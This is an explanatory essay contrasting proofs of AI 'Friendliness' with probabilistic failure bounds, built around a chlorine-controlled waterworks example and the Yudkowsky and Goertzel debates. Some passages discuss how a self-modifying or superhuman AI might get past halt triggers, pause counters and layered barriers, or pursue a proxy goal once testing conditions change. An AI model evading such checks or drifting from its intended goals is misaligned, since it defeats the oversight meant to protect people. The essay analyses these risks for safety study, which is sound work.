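# Proving an AI Friendly or Bounding Its Chance of Failure

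## What is the difference between proving an AI friendly and bounding its chance of failure?

Anyone who wants to use an AI far more capable than any person needs some reason, in advance, to think it will not cause a disaster. Proving the AI friendly would mean showing that its goals serve human beings and that it will act well whatever happens. A bound on its chance of failure is a claim about probability: the chance of some defined catastrophe is below a number small enough that people can reasonably go ahead. Some early writers on machine superintelligence wanted a proof of friendliness. The idea of bounding the risk comes from engineering, where the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants have long had to argue about rates of failure.

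Engineers set out such an argument in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts: objectives, which define "safe enough"; an argument that the system meets them; evidence for the argument; and a scope, the conditions under which the argument holds. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and that the method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. It also quotes a widely used AI version, from Clymer and colleagues, which requires a rationale that a system is "unlikely to cause significant harm" in a particular setting, but not that it does good.

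### Two claims about one waterworks

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length document from the non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. The capital F distinguishes this technical term from everyday friendliness, such as a chatbot's pleasant manners. A Friendly AI has goals that are good for humanity, and it keeps them while it redesigns itself to become much more intelligent than its makers. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out designs that work only as long as the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. A perfect Friendly AI would create zero risk, but Yudkowsky offered this as an exercise in imagining perfection, before considering any design trade-offs.

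Suppose that a town hands its waterworks to an AI controller, which reads the sensors, runs the pumps and decides how much chlorine goes into the water. The town council could ask the developer to establish either of these:

- Friendliness: in every situation that can arise, the controller does what is good for the people it affects.
- A risk bound: the probability that the controller sends dangerously over-chlorinated water to more than 1,000 homes in a given year is at most ε.

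Let ε (epsilon) be a small number, such as one in ten million, π the controller's policy, which is the rule that maps situations to actions, and C the chlorine catastrophe. Friendliness means that π(s) is good for every situation s, and the risk bound is P(C in a year) ≤ ε.

A friendly controller has to behave well in a flood, during a strike at the pumping station, and when the mayor orders it to cut off a district because of how it voted. Proving that it will requires knowing what "good" means in each case. The risk bound requires only a defined event, a unit of exposure (here a year, elsewhere perhaps a request or a deployment) and a value for ε. But it limits only how often that one event happens. The controller could waste electricity for decades, or give the richer streets better pressure, without violating the bound. It could even satisfy the bound by closing every valve in town, since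 nobody would then drink too much chlorine.

A bound also means little if one of its parts is missing. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) work through a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional robotics firm that wants an AI agent to write code for its machines. The main claim is that the probability of unacceptable harm stays under 1 in 10,000 over three months, and RobotCorp has to revalidate the case if it moves to a newer model. Buhl and colleagues give a sample objective in which risk becomes unacceptable at 1 in 10 million per year for an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Over a year, RobotCorp's target allows roughly 4 in 10,000, some 4,000 times the other figure, but it is not necessarily laxer, because the harms are different. How small ε should be is a separate question, which makes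 sense only once the event and the unit are specified.

### What is claimed, and how strongly

Proving an AI friendly differs from bounding its chance of failure in two ways, which discussions of AI safety often fail to separate. The first is the property claimed, which may be something good or the absence of a harm. The second is the strength of the claim, which may hold with certainty or only with high probability. Property and strength can vary separately, so there are four possible claims about the waterworks.

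| | Certainly | With high probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Something good** | In every situation, the controller does what is good for the townspeople. | On any given day, with probability at least 99%, the controller runs the supply as the residents would wish. |
| **Absence of a harm** | In no state of the pipe network does the controller push chlorine above the legal limit. | The chance that over-chlorinated water reaches more than 1,000 homes is at most one in ten million per year. |

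All four kinds of claim appear in the literature. Ruling out a harm with certainty is a common goal in control engineering. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) mentions guarantees that a controller will keep a drone or robot inside a safe region, and proposes DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Researchers in computational learning theory usually prove that a good property holds with high probability, namely that a learning method will reach a given level of performance with at least a given probability.

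The grid matters because an objection to one feature of a claim may not apply to the other. Weakening "certainly Friendly" to "99% likely to be Friendly" answers a critic who holds that nobody can be certain of anything about a complicated machine. It doesn't answer a critic who doubts that anyone can define "good", because the 99% claim needs the same definition. Answering that critic requires changing the property and claiming only that some specified harm will not occur.

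A single argument can also use one property as the reason for the other. Barrett and colleagues describe a possible safety case in which harm cannot arise in any setting because the AI is aligned, meaning it has the intended goals and values. Such a case would be very useful to a company building products on the model, but Barrett and colleagues know of no example.

The line between doing good and avoiding harm is also less sharp than a table makes it look. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a formal definition of harm in which every outcome has a utility, a number from 0 to 1, and every context has a default utility, the level that people there can normally expect. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default when some alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose ordinary tap water in the town rates 0.8, and this is the default. If the controller overdoses the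 supply and the outcome is 0.3, when a normal dose would have given 0.8, the overdose is a harm. If the controller overlooks a pumping schedule that would have halved everyone's bills and raised the utility to 0.9, the town still gets its usual 0.8, so this is a missed benefit rather than a harm. A claim about harm therefore still depends on value judgments, because somebody has to rate the outcomes and choose the default.

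The list of harms can also grow. The council will soon want to rule out the trick with the closed valves, so it adds a rule that no home may go a day without water, then rules about pressure and bills. A specification is a formal statement of what counts as acceptable behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from Level 0, where there is none, to Level 7, which covers everything humans might want in every context. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties, like the chlorine limit, are Level 3. A full proof of Friendliness would need something close to Level 7. The rows of the grid therefore differ in how much of human value the specification has to include.

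### A bound can have a proof too

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the steps, that a design or program meets its specification. It doesn't prove that the specification is right. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, pairs verification with the question "did I build the system right?" and validation with "did I build the right system?" For example, if someone enters the wrong chlorine limit, a verified controller may still enforce it.

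A proof about the waterworks also needs a world model, which is a formal description of the pipes, pumps, sensors and demand. Without one, the prover can check which commands the controller sends to the pumps but not what comes out of the taps. The result is a model-relative guarantee, which holds only if the specification and the world model are right. "Certainly" in the grid should be read with that condition. In the online post *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critic of Yudkowsky's institute raised a simpler worry, that the proof of Friendliness might contain a mistake.

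A classical proof of safety is a bound on the probability of failure where the bound is zero. In the formal version of Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, a specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a policy and a world model, and a verifier computes or estimates that number. Suppose the number is the probability, within the world model, that the chlorine catastrophe happens. Proving that the catastrophe never happens means proving that the number is 0, and proving a risk bound means proving that it is at most ε. Level 9 on their 0-to-10 scale for verifiers includes both, because any sound upper bound on the probability of failure qualifies.

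A small proof of this kind needs only arithmetic. Suppose that over-chlorinated water can reach homes only on a day when two sensors both fail, that each sensor fails on at most one day in 1,000, and that the failures are independent. The chance of both failing on the same day is then at most 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Over a year the chance is at most 365 in a million, or about 1 in 2,700, which is much higher than the council's one in ten million. The derivation is rigorous, but its premises may be false. If a single lightning strike can knock out both sensors, which is called a common-cause failure, then the failures are not independent and the two probabilities can't simply be multiplied.

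The probabilities in a failure bound can be of different kinds. The sensor's failure rate of one day in 1,000 is a frequency, which the council can check by counting failures over many days. There is no record of past cases to count for the chance that the controller picked up a goal in training that will lead it to deceive the engineers, so any number given for it is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* contrasts AI catastrophe with asteroid strikes in a similar way. Astronomers can gather data that bear on the rate of impacts without waiting for an impact, and enough data brings people with different initial guesses to the same answer, whereas estimates of AI catastrophe continue to depend on the initial guess.

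A single claim may contain both kinds of probability. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses a definition in which a claim limits both the value of some property and the uncertainty about whether the value falls within those limits. The council's claim might be that the yearly rate of overdosing is below one in ten million, and that the engineers are 95% confident of this. The rate is a fact about the waterworks, but the 95% may be only the engineers' considered opinion.

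### Three meanings of "too low to be plausible"

Suppose the developer tells the council that a chlorine disaster is too unlikely to be plausible. This can mean that its probability is below a threshold the council stated beforehand. The test gives a clear yes or no, provided someone has a number to compare with the threshold and a reason for setting the threshold there, but either may be missing. One of the unresolved objections that Barrett and colleagues list to their own case is that nobody has derived the figure of 1 in 10,000 or assessed how much confidence it deserves.

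The developer may instead mean that the new risk is negligible compared with the risks already present. If the old, hand-run waterworks had a contamination scare about once in 20 years, residents would not notice an extra one-in-a-million chance per year. The review *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes absolute safety claims from marginal ones, which state that a system is at least as safe as some comparator. The developer's argument is marginal, so it depends heavily on the comparator. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) puts the rate of Earth-destroying events from outside causes at no more than one per billion years, with 99.9% confidence. A one-in-ten-million yearly chance that an AI ends human life would be tiny compared with the rate of the town's contamination scares, yet it is at least 100 times that natural rate. Small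 risks also add up across many installations. If 10,000 towns install the controller and each adds an independent risk of one in a million per year, the chance of a disaster somewhere is about 1 in 100 every year.

The remaining meaning is that nobody knows of any way the disaster could happen. For example, the chlorine tank may be so small that emptying it all at once would not exceed the limit. The equivalent in AI safety cases is the inability argument, which Buhl and colleagues explain as the claim that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. Chemistry and arithmetic can establish this for the tank, but examiners of a capable AI can list only the routes to harm that they imagine. Barrett and colleagues record the objection that an AI may use strategies with no human analogue, and they expect inability arguments to fail for the most capable systems.

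An argument about mechanisms does not by itself give a probability, so it cannot show that a risk is below the council's threshold. The engineers may also know exactly how an intruder could reach the dosing valve through a maintenance port and still have good evidence that the chance of this happening is below one in ten million a year.

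## What did the call for provable Friendliness ask for?

Yudkowsky wanted proof as a way to lower an AI's probability of failure. An AI that improves itself may rewrite its own code an enormous number of times, and he wanted to stop each rewrite from adding a new chance of ruin. Proof was the only tool he knew that might do this. People who called for a provably Friendly AI got a reputation for demanding certainty, but in the early literature, proving an AI Friendly and bounding its chance of failure are more closely related than they look.

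### Error correction first, proof later

In his 2001 book, Yudkowsky relied heavily on error correction. He regarded mistakes by the programmers as nearly certain and wanted an architecture that could recover from them and survive flipped bits in memory and changes that had only half spread through the code. But he told designers to assume that the first AI to outgrow human intelligence would have to get there with "zero nonrecoverable errors", and to "oversolve" the problem to leave a wide safety margin. He answered the question of what happens if something goes wrong anyway with "Nothing in this world is perfectly safe."

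One of Yudkowsky's safeguards was an improvements counter, ordinary code that tracks how many times the AI has improved itself since a programmer last checked. Suppose a primitive AI normally makes 1,000 improvements a day. After 50,000 unchecked improvements, it stops improving itself. If the count still reaches 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down. He called this makeshift, and expected a more mature AI to cooperate with such a pause only if its own goals gave it a reason to.

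He was also prepared to release an AI that fell short of the ideal. A marginal safety argument would justify this if waiting for a better one reduced the risk only slightly compared with the danger that nanotechnology, biological weapons or somebody else's AI would cause a catastrophe in the meantime.

By January 2005, Yudkowsky had stated the standard as a probability. *Technical definitions of FAI* (Yudkowsky, 2005), a mailing-list message, defined assurance of Friendliness as an accurate model of the AI that puts essentially all of its probability on Friendly outcomes. An accurate model must, among other things, be calibrated, so that about 90% of the things it rates as 90% likely happen. The assurance also depends on the chips working as their designer said they would. In the waterworks grid, this is a good property claimed with very high probability.

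Yudkowsky saw proof as a means to this goal. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, by Luke Muehlhauser, who was running MIRI in 2013, reproduces a mailing-list comment from September 2005 in which Yudkowsky compared the AI's rewrites to computer chips. No known algorithm could prove a processor design correct unaided within the age of the universe, he wrote, but if people choose the intermediate results, a machine can verify the whole proof. He valued such proofs because length does not weaken them. If the logical system is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps deserves as much trust as a proof of ten. He did not value them for certainty, since the system might be inconsistent without anyone knowing.

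Informal arguments lack this property. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being sound and errors are independent, a ten-step argument has about a 99% chance of holding, while a ten-thousand-step argument has about a 1 in 22,000 chance.

Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could produce machine-checked proofs for its own rewrites once it reasoned at least as well as a human mathematician, which no AI did in 2005. His blog posts of 2008 were less clear. In October he wrote of a "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the phrase. In December he described a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications", and said he could see no other way to hit so narrow a target. The proofs in the December post would apply to the AI's changes to itself, and some would only have to rule out disaster.

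### The arithmetic of a billion changes

The central argument appears in a reply that Yudkowsky wrote under *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan* ("SI" is the Singularity Institute, MIRI's earlier name). Suppose that an AI rewrites itself n times, and that each rewrite has a chance p of corrupting its goals, given that they were sound until then. The chance that the goals survive all n rewrites is

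(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np), when p is small.

Yudkowsky spoke of a billion modifications and gave no value for p, the chance of failure per modification. If p were one in a million, which would be good for most engineering work, np would be 1,000 and the chance of survival would be about e^(−1000), or one in 10^434. To keep the total risk under 1%, the designers would need a p of about 10^(−11), or one in 100 billion.

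Yudkowsky wrote that over so many modifications any probability of failure per modification "will sum to ~1", which is too strong. If that probability, p, were one in a trillion, the total risk over a billion modifications would be only 0.1%. The total risk depends on whether np is small, where n is the number of modifications, and Yudkowsky saw no way to make it small by the methods others were proposing.

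Now suppose the AI never changes itself without a machine-checked proof that the change preserves its goals. If the proof system is sound and the formal statement of "preserves its goals" is right, every rewrite is safe for the same reason. If either is wrong, the AI may go wrong at the first rewrite or at the millionth. The rewrites now share one large uncertainty instead of each adding its own. If q is the chance that this shared foundation is faulty, and r is the chance per rewrite of some leftover accident, such as a hardware fault, the total chance of failure over n rewrites is at most about q + nr. With q at 1% and r at 10^(−13), that is 1.01% over a billion rewrites, compared with practically 100% without the proofs.

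A shared fault was a problem for the waterworks because the town needed only one of its two sensors to work. In a chain of self-modifications, every step has to succeed, so the chain is more likely to succeed if the steps succeed or fail together. In his reply, Yudkowsky rejected "some imaginary 100% perfect safety concept" and said his method would not be 100% safe. He aimed to avoid a separate risk at each step, which he thought feasible because the early self-modifications would take place inside a computer chip, a highly deterministic environment.

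The bound of 1.01% is only as good as the figure for q, which is a credence and not a frequency.

### What the theorems would cover

In the transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (Open Philanthropy, 2014), Yudkowsky answered questions from two sceptics, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. He told them that the theorems would be about the AI's reasoning, not the outside world. The AI would still estimate probabilities about the world, sometimes poorly. But the core of self-modification would contain "something that always works", because it would resemble theorem-proving.

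Large parts of the AI did not need such rigour. Yudkowsky was willing to put a well-understood statistical vision system into a Friendly AI, since such a system forms beliefs and does not decide what to do. He was nervous about components that choose policies, especially those whose policies govern how the AI changes itself, because a mistake there could distort the purpose of every later version.

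Steinhardt asked whether Yudkowsky would trust any statistical guarantee. Yudkowsky said that he would gladly accept a 99.999% chance of success, and that a Friendly AI would look just like that, with a few more nines. That leaves a one in 100,000 chance of failure, and two more nines would reduce it to the town council's one in ten million. Yudkowsky didn't believe that a statistical testing procedure could reach even 90%. He also found the 90% figure suspicious, because anyone who could really establish it for such a complex system could very likely raise it to 99.99999% with some more work.

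His doubts about testing came from what he called context change. An AI might make people happy in 10,000 trials because its actual goal is to make them smile, and cheering them up is the only way it can do that so far. Once it is powerful enough to cover the world with smiley faces, it no longer needs to make people happy. The programmers' record of 10,000 successes was sound, but the next case came from a different distribution.

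Vladimir Nesov, a regular participant in the online debates, used "provable" still more loosely, to mean that the designers know what they are doing. On his reading, someone who knows that a plan has a 1% chance of working already has a design for a Friendly AI, though a bad one, and should use it if the alternative is near-certain doom. But he thought this would be an odd state of knowledge, because anyone who understood the problem well enough to know that the chance was 1% could probably find a design that was almost sure to work. He did not count an uninformed hunch that a plan might work as a 1% chance.

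By 2013 staff at MIRI were trying to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because so many people misunderstood it. Muehlhauser's article explains the problem with an example from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that any efficient way to break his encryption system would also give an efficient way to factor large numbers. People described the system as "provably secure", although nobody had proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen, which Rabin's formal requirements had not covered.

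Muehlhauser wrote that a proof of Friendliness would leave similar doubts, because the formal definition might omit something people care about and the reasoning might contain an error. He claimed only that proofs provide more confidence than we could otherwise have, all else equal, and that they usefully complement testing. He did not expect them to cover a whole AI, since perhaps only its top layer of control would be simple enough. He summarized the institute's message as "If we prove it correct, it might work," and added that without a proof it definitely won't. This second claim is much stronger than the first, but Muehlhauser did not argue for it in the article, and it is hard to see what could support it except the compounding of errors.

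### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, who had once held the title of research director at the Singularity Institute, led OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AI with general intelligence. When he blogged about his work in 2010, commenters told him that building such an AI without a proof of Friendliness amounted to killing everyone. He answered in an essay that also appeared on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He named the thesis that advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race the "Scary Idea".

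Goertzel complained that he had never seen a clear argument for the thesis, so he put one together from what its supporters said:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them.
- Once an AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that people can't stop it (a "hard takeoff").
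- A hard takeoff that starts from anything but a provably Friendly design will very probably be fatal.

He accepted that the conclusion follows from the premises and found the one about random minds reasonably plausible, but the others did not persuade him. He thought human values were fairly robust because they have changed throughout history and take many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely before an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. He had no strong view of how a takeoff would end if the AI seemed friendly but had not been proven so, and suspected that the outcome depends on many features of the AI, which researchers would identify over the following years and decades. He also pointed out that a frightening outcome can be possible without being likely.

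He also doubted that anyone could produce the proof, for reasons covered in the next section. He proposed an experimental approach instead, in which researchers would build artificial toddlers, laboratory assistants and video-game characters, study how they behave ethically as well as how they think, and develop a theory from the results. People could then decide, with much better knowledge, whether to continue or stop.

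Goertzel's reconstruction leaves out the billion self-modifications. The premise about fragile values is related, but a value system can be robust to small differences at the start and still be lost through a long series of copying errors. His essay therefore does not answer the compounding argument directly, though his expectation of a gradual path weakens it, because people would have time to inspect the changes and step in.

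### The case for imperfect safeguards

*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, the post that prompted Yudkowsky's reply and which Kaj Sotala co-wrote, argues that teams willing to use messy designs will probably build a powerful AI before a team that is waiting for a perfect theory. Safety measures for messy designs are therefore worth having, even if they are poor. The post compares a 10% chance of achieving complete safety with a 40% chance of achieving "a 40% promise of safety". Multiplying the figures gives 10% for the first option and 16% for the second.

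Yudkowsky disputed the inputs to this comparison. He had seen many schemes whose inventors gave them a 40% chance of working, and he was sure the true figure was zero. He argued that people who are satisfied with 40% stop thinking before they find the flaw in their design, so their real chance of doom is close to 100%, not 60%. If a scheme thought to have a 40% chance of working really has less than a 25% chance, the perfect theory comes out ahead.

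The post concedes that attempting a proof, even with a low chance of success, could be the right choice if a hard takeoff were certain to follow soon after the first AI. But it denies that anyone knows this, and adds that an intuitive "99%" should usually be read as 70%. It also argues that, whether or not there is a hard takeoff, engineers who implement a provably Friendly design will have to make compromises and will make errors, so the finished machine will need the same protections as a messy one.

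In the comments, a supporter of layered security suggested surrounding the AI with many fallible barriers, such as triggers that halt it when it enters dangerous territory. If the AI has a 10% chance of getting past each of three barriers, and the failures are independent, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past all three. Another commenter thought this hopeless, because a superhuman AI would find a single weakness that no human had imagined and that defeats every barrier. The barriers would then fail together, so three would be no better than one. The supporter replied that this was "ascribing magical powers" to the AI. Extra barriers still add some protection unless their failures are perfectly correlated.

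Yudkowsky accepted triggers as a fallback because they might reveal that an approach was unsafe early enough for its designers to abandon it. He thought it suicidal to patch the problem and carry on as if that had fixed the AI. The AI developer Michael Wilson also worried that small flaws grow under repeated self-modification, and he preferred provable Friendliness "if it's available". But he too wanted many layers of redundancy around it, so the choice between proof and safeguards was less stark than the quarrel suggests.

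### How many changes, and how independent?

The compounding argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the numbers used. The figure of a billion modifications is the easiest to question. At the 1,000 improvements a day of Yudkowsky's primitive AI, a billion would take more than 2,700 years, so the figure assumes a far faster AI. People could also limit how many modifications the AI is allowed to make. With p at one in a million, 10,000 modifications carry a total risk of 1%. Most modifications may also pose no such risk. If only 1,000 of the billion touch the goals or the code that governs self-modification, and the rest cannot affect them, the total risk is 0.1%. Yudkowsky's distinction between parts that need rigour and parts that don't is a way to reduce the number of dangerous changes.

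The chance of error may also fall as the AI becomes more capable. If it is 0.5% at the first rewrite and halves at each one after that, the total stays below 1% however many rewrites follow. Yudkowsky gave Open Philanthropy's group a reason for pessimism, which was that "reality bites back" when an AI's beliefs are wrong but not when its values are. An AI that comes to think that objects fall upward will soon notice that something is wrong, but if a tenth of its goals change, nothing it observes will show that this was a mistake. This explains why a corrupted goal would stay corrupted, but it does not show that the chance of corruption is constant, since an AI whose goals are still sound has every reason to become more careful as it gets better at rewriting itself.

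Steinhardt and Amodei suspected that fragile designs would reveal their flaws sooner. Steinhardt said that the world changes all the time, so an AI that could not cope with change would fail before it became dangerous. Amodei expected some correlation between whether an AI is safe and whether it works at all. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the correlation exists only because an AI has to work in order to be safe, and that a working AI could still be unsafe.

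The independence assumption has the most surprising consequences, because it can also help the designers. *One or more AIs??*, another mailing-list message, describes messengers who must get through a series of dangers, and who can merge into one messenger with a spare for every part. If a single messenger fails at some stage with probability P, the merged one fails there with probability P², since both copies of the part have to break. A second checker can reduce the risk from self-modification in the same way, without a proof. If it examines each rewrite, and errs as rarely as the first checker and independently of it, the chance of an undetected corruption drops from one in a million to one in a trillion per rewrite. Over a billion rewrites, the total chance drops from near certainty to 0.1%.

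The total risk then depends on how many of the corruptions that get past the first checker also get past the second. If the second misses one in 1,000 of them, the total risk is back up to 63%. To keep the risk under 1%, it can miss no more than about one in 100,000. Two checkers designed by the same people, or by the AI itself, could easily share more blind spots than that. Pausing for human inspection every 50,000 improvements has the same limit, because the inspectors would have to recognise nearly every corrupted goal from the outside. A machine-checked proof is an obvious candidate for a checker that reliable, provided that someone can write down what it should prove.

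## Why is a proof of Friendliness judged out of reach?

Critics give five main reasons for doubting that anyone will prove an AI Friendly. Nobody can formally define what is good. A proof covers a model of the world, and the world may differ from the model. Two results in mathematical logic, Rice's theorem and Löb's theorem, seem to rule out parts of the project. Finally, the most capable AI systems are trained neural networks, which have no design for a prover to reason from. Designers can largely work around the two theorems, although these seem the most decisive objections. The lack of a definition and the opacity of trained networks are much more serious obstacles, and AI-written proofs have so far done little to address either.

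### Writing down what is good

A computer can check a proof only if every term in the theorem has a formal definition. Engineers can define "at most 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre" using quantities that any world model of the waterworks contains. "The controller does what is good for the townspeople" has no such definition, and simple attempts to write one fail. If the definition requires that no resident ever lacks water, the controller can satisfy it by driving all the residents out of town. In MIRI's article on provable security, Muehlhauser judged that friendliness is much harder to specify than security because it takes "a heavy dose of philosophy", which he thought humans are notoriously bad at.

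In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) developed this difficulty into the Enumeration Paradox. People use machine learning because they cannot write out all the rules for acting well. Such a system learns a rule from examples, so making it safe requires examples that cover the whole rule, and producing those requires the list that nobody could write. Yao concluded that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. But the argument assumes that covering a rule's cases is the only way to convey it. A chlorine limit fits on one line, applies to situations that nobody has listed, and can be written in ordinary code outside the network. The argument is stronger for Yao's own examples, "be helpful" and "avoid harm".

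Yao also pointed out that people disagree about what is unsafe, and that every possible behaviour can end up being unsafe by someone's standard. If one resident counts any chlorine in tap water as a harm and a neighbour counts unchlorinated water as a harm, no water supply is safe by both standards.

Dalrymple's answer is to ask for less. His deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that safety needs only a specification of harms to avoid ("deontic" refers to what an agent must or must not do). For example, nobody has to understand what makes music good in order to protect people's hearing, because it is enough to keep the sound below 80 decibels. The hypothesis concerns features of a trajectory, which is one possible course of events in the world model over a finite time. Each feature has a value of zero or less, and zero means no violation. Dalrymple conjectures that there is a set of such features,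 all understandable to humans, for which two things hold:

- If every feature stays near zero, humanity very probably survives.
- Keeping every feature at zero is feasible, with high probability, using technology within the reach of science.

He expects the features to describe boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings. An AI that protected these boundaries would prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

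A specification of this kind would be far shorter than a definition of the good, but a proof that an AI meets it would not be a proof of Friendliness. In the waterworks grid, the claim would belong in the row about avoiding harm rather than the row about doing good. The link between the features and survival is a conjecture about the real world, which no proof checker can confirm. For example, a voice at 60 decibels is too quiet to damage anyone's hearing, but it can still persuade an engineer to open the dosing valve. Dalrymple intends the approach as a stopgap for an AI that does a few limited jobs, such as supplying clean water, and he is optimistic about specifications that hold up for weeks while people look for something better.

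### A correct proof about the wrong world

Even with a perfect definition, the model used in a proof would still differ from the world. Rivest's attack on Rabin's encryption scheme shows how a system can fail while the theorem about it remains true. In Rabin's scheme, the public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message m, the sender computes m² and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. The receiver knows the primes and can use them to find the square roots. Rabin proved that, for anyone else, finding the roots is as hard as factoring n.

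The attacker picks a number r, encrypts it, and persuades the receiver to decrypt the result. Suppose n = 77 and r = 10. The square of 10 is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The number 23 has four square roots modulo 77 (10, 32, 45 and 67), and the receiver cannot tell which one the attacker started from. If the receiver replies with 45, the attacker computes 45 − 10 = 35 and finds that the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7, one of the two secret primes. A reply of 32 reveals the other prime, 11, in the same way, so about half of attempts succeed.

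The attack follows directly from Rabin's proof, because a receiver who decrypts strangers' messages gives the attacker an efficient way to find the roots. Rabin's model of the attacker did not include such a receiver.

Muehlhauser gave other examples. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to attack an early version of RSA, another widely used encryption system, by studying the error messages it returned after failed attempts. Side-channel attacks can sometimes recover secrets through statistical analysis of the power a chip draws and the radiation it gives off. Security proofs usually leave such channels out of the model.

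Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) extends the worry to an AI's proofs about its environment. The AI must first assume how probable various environments are, and these assumptions are arbitrary, so its proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Only its proofs in pure mathematics avoid this problem.

The best reply is to prove things only about parts of the world that people can model very accurately, but this would not prove Friendliness, which is a claim about what happens to people. Yudkowsky planned such theorems about reasoning inside a chip. Side channels do not refute them, because a chip that leaks information through its power supply still computes the right answer. But a proof confined to the chip could show only that the AI's goals have not changed, and not that acting on them will, for example, keep the water clean.

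### Rice's theorem does not cover every proof

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, applies to any property of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written, that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no procedure can examine every possible program, always finish, and always answer correctly whether the program has the property. "Never requests too much chlorine" is such a property, so nobody can write a universal safety checker.

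Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, applied this to AI systems that rewrite themselves. They considered an automatic gate that must accept or reject each proposed update. Ideally the gate would be sound, accepting only improvements, and complete, accepting every improvement. But someone can write a program that runs the gate on the program's own code, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The gate is wrong either way. Moser and colleagues showed that the problem remains if the gate can make random choices and err up to a third of the time, or if it only has to find one improvement among the proposals.

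None of this prevents a proof about a particular program. If the gate rejects the contrary program, the town loses a controller that would have behaved well, but no harm follows. So a gate can be sound if its users accept losing some good programs. It can reject every program that comes without a valid proof, and designers can write programs that are easy to prove things about. For example, suppose one part of the software requests a dose d, the legal limit is L, and the final line of code sends the pump the smaller of the two, min(d, L). The proof that the pump never receives a value above L is trivial, and it holds even if d comes from a neural network that nobody understands.

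This method works for chlorine because the whole supply passes through one valve and the danger can be measured with one number. Nobody knows of a similar place to enforce Friendliness.

Moser and colleagues found that a gate can be both sound and complete if it runs each candidate for a limited time and chooses from a finite list. The guarantee then applies to the score measured within that time. They also constructed a chain of updates in which every step raises this measured score and lowers the true one. For instance, if engineers test a controller over 30 simulated days, each update could gain points by delaying more of the pipe damage until day 31. The fault lies in the choice of score, so this is the specification problem again.

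### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

Löb's theorem poses a problem for the plan of letting an AI rewrite itself only when it can prove the rewrite safe. Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T, acts only if T proves the action safe, and wants to hand over to a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule in T. The agent cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because it cannot foresee them. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, then at MIRI, called reasoning about such a successor Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is to predict a mind smarter than one's own. The agent needs a general guarantee: for every action b, if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

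*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states Löb's theorem, which says that if a proof system T proves "if T proves X, then X", then T proves X. Suppose an agent uses T, and T proves that whatever it proves is true. Let X be "opening every dosing valve is safe". The agent could then prove "if T proves X, then X", so by Löb's theorem it could also prove X. The same argument works for every other action, so an agent that can prove its own proof system trustworthy can prove that any action is safe.

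The theorem itself has a short proof. Write □A for "T proves A", and assume that T proves □X → X.

1. There is a sentence S that T proves equivalent to □S → X. In words, S is the sentence "if T proves this sentence, then X".
2. If T proved S, it would also prove □S, because a proof is something that T can check. From S and □S it would prove X. T can carry out this reasoning, so T proves □S → □X.
3. Together with the assumption □X → X, this gives □S → X.
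4. But □S → X is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
5. Since T proves S, it also proves □S.
6. From □S and □S → X, T proves X.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem for AI in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", which approve successors like themselves. Letting each successor use a weaker system avoids the problem for only a limited number of handovers. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉, but after ten handovers the successor uses T₀ and cannot approve another agent that uses T₀. According to Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen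 level of deductive power.

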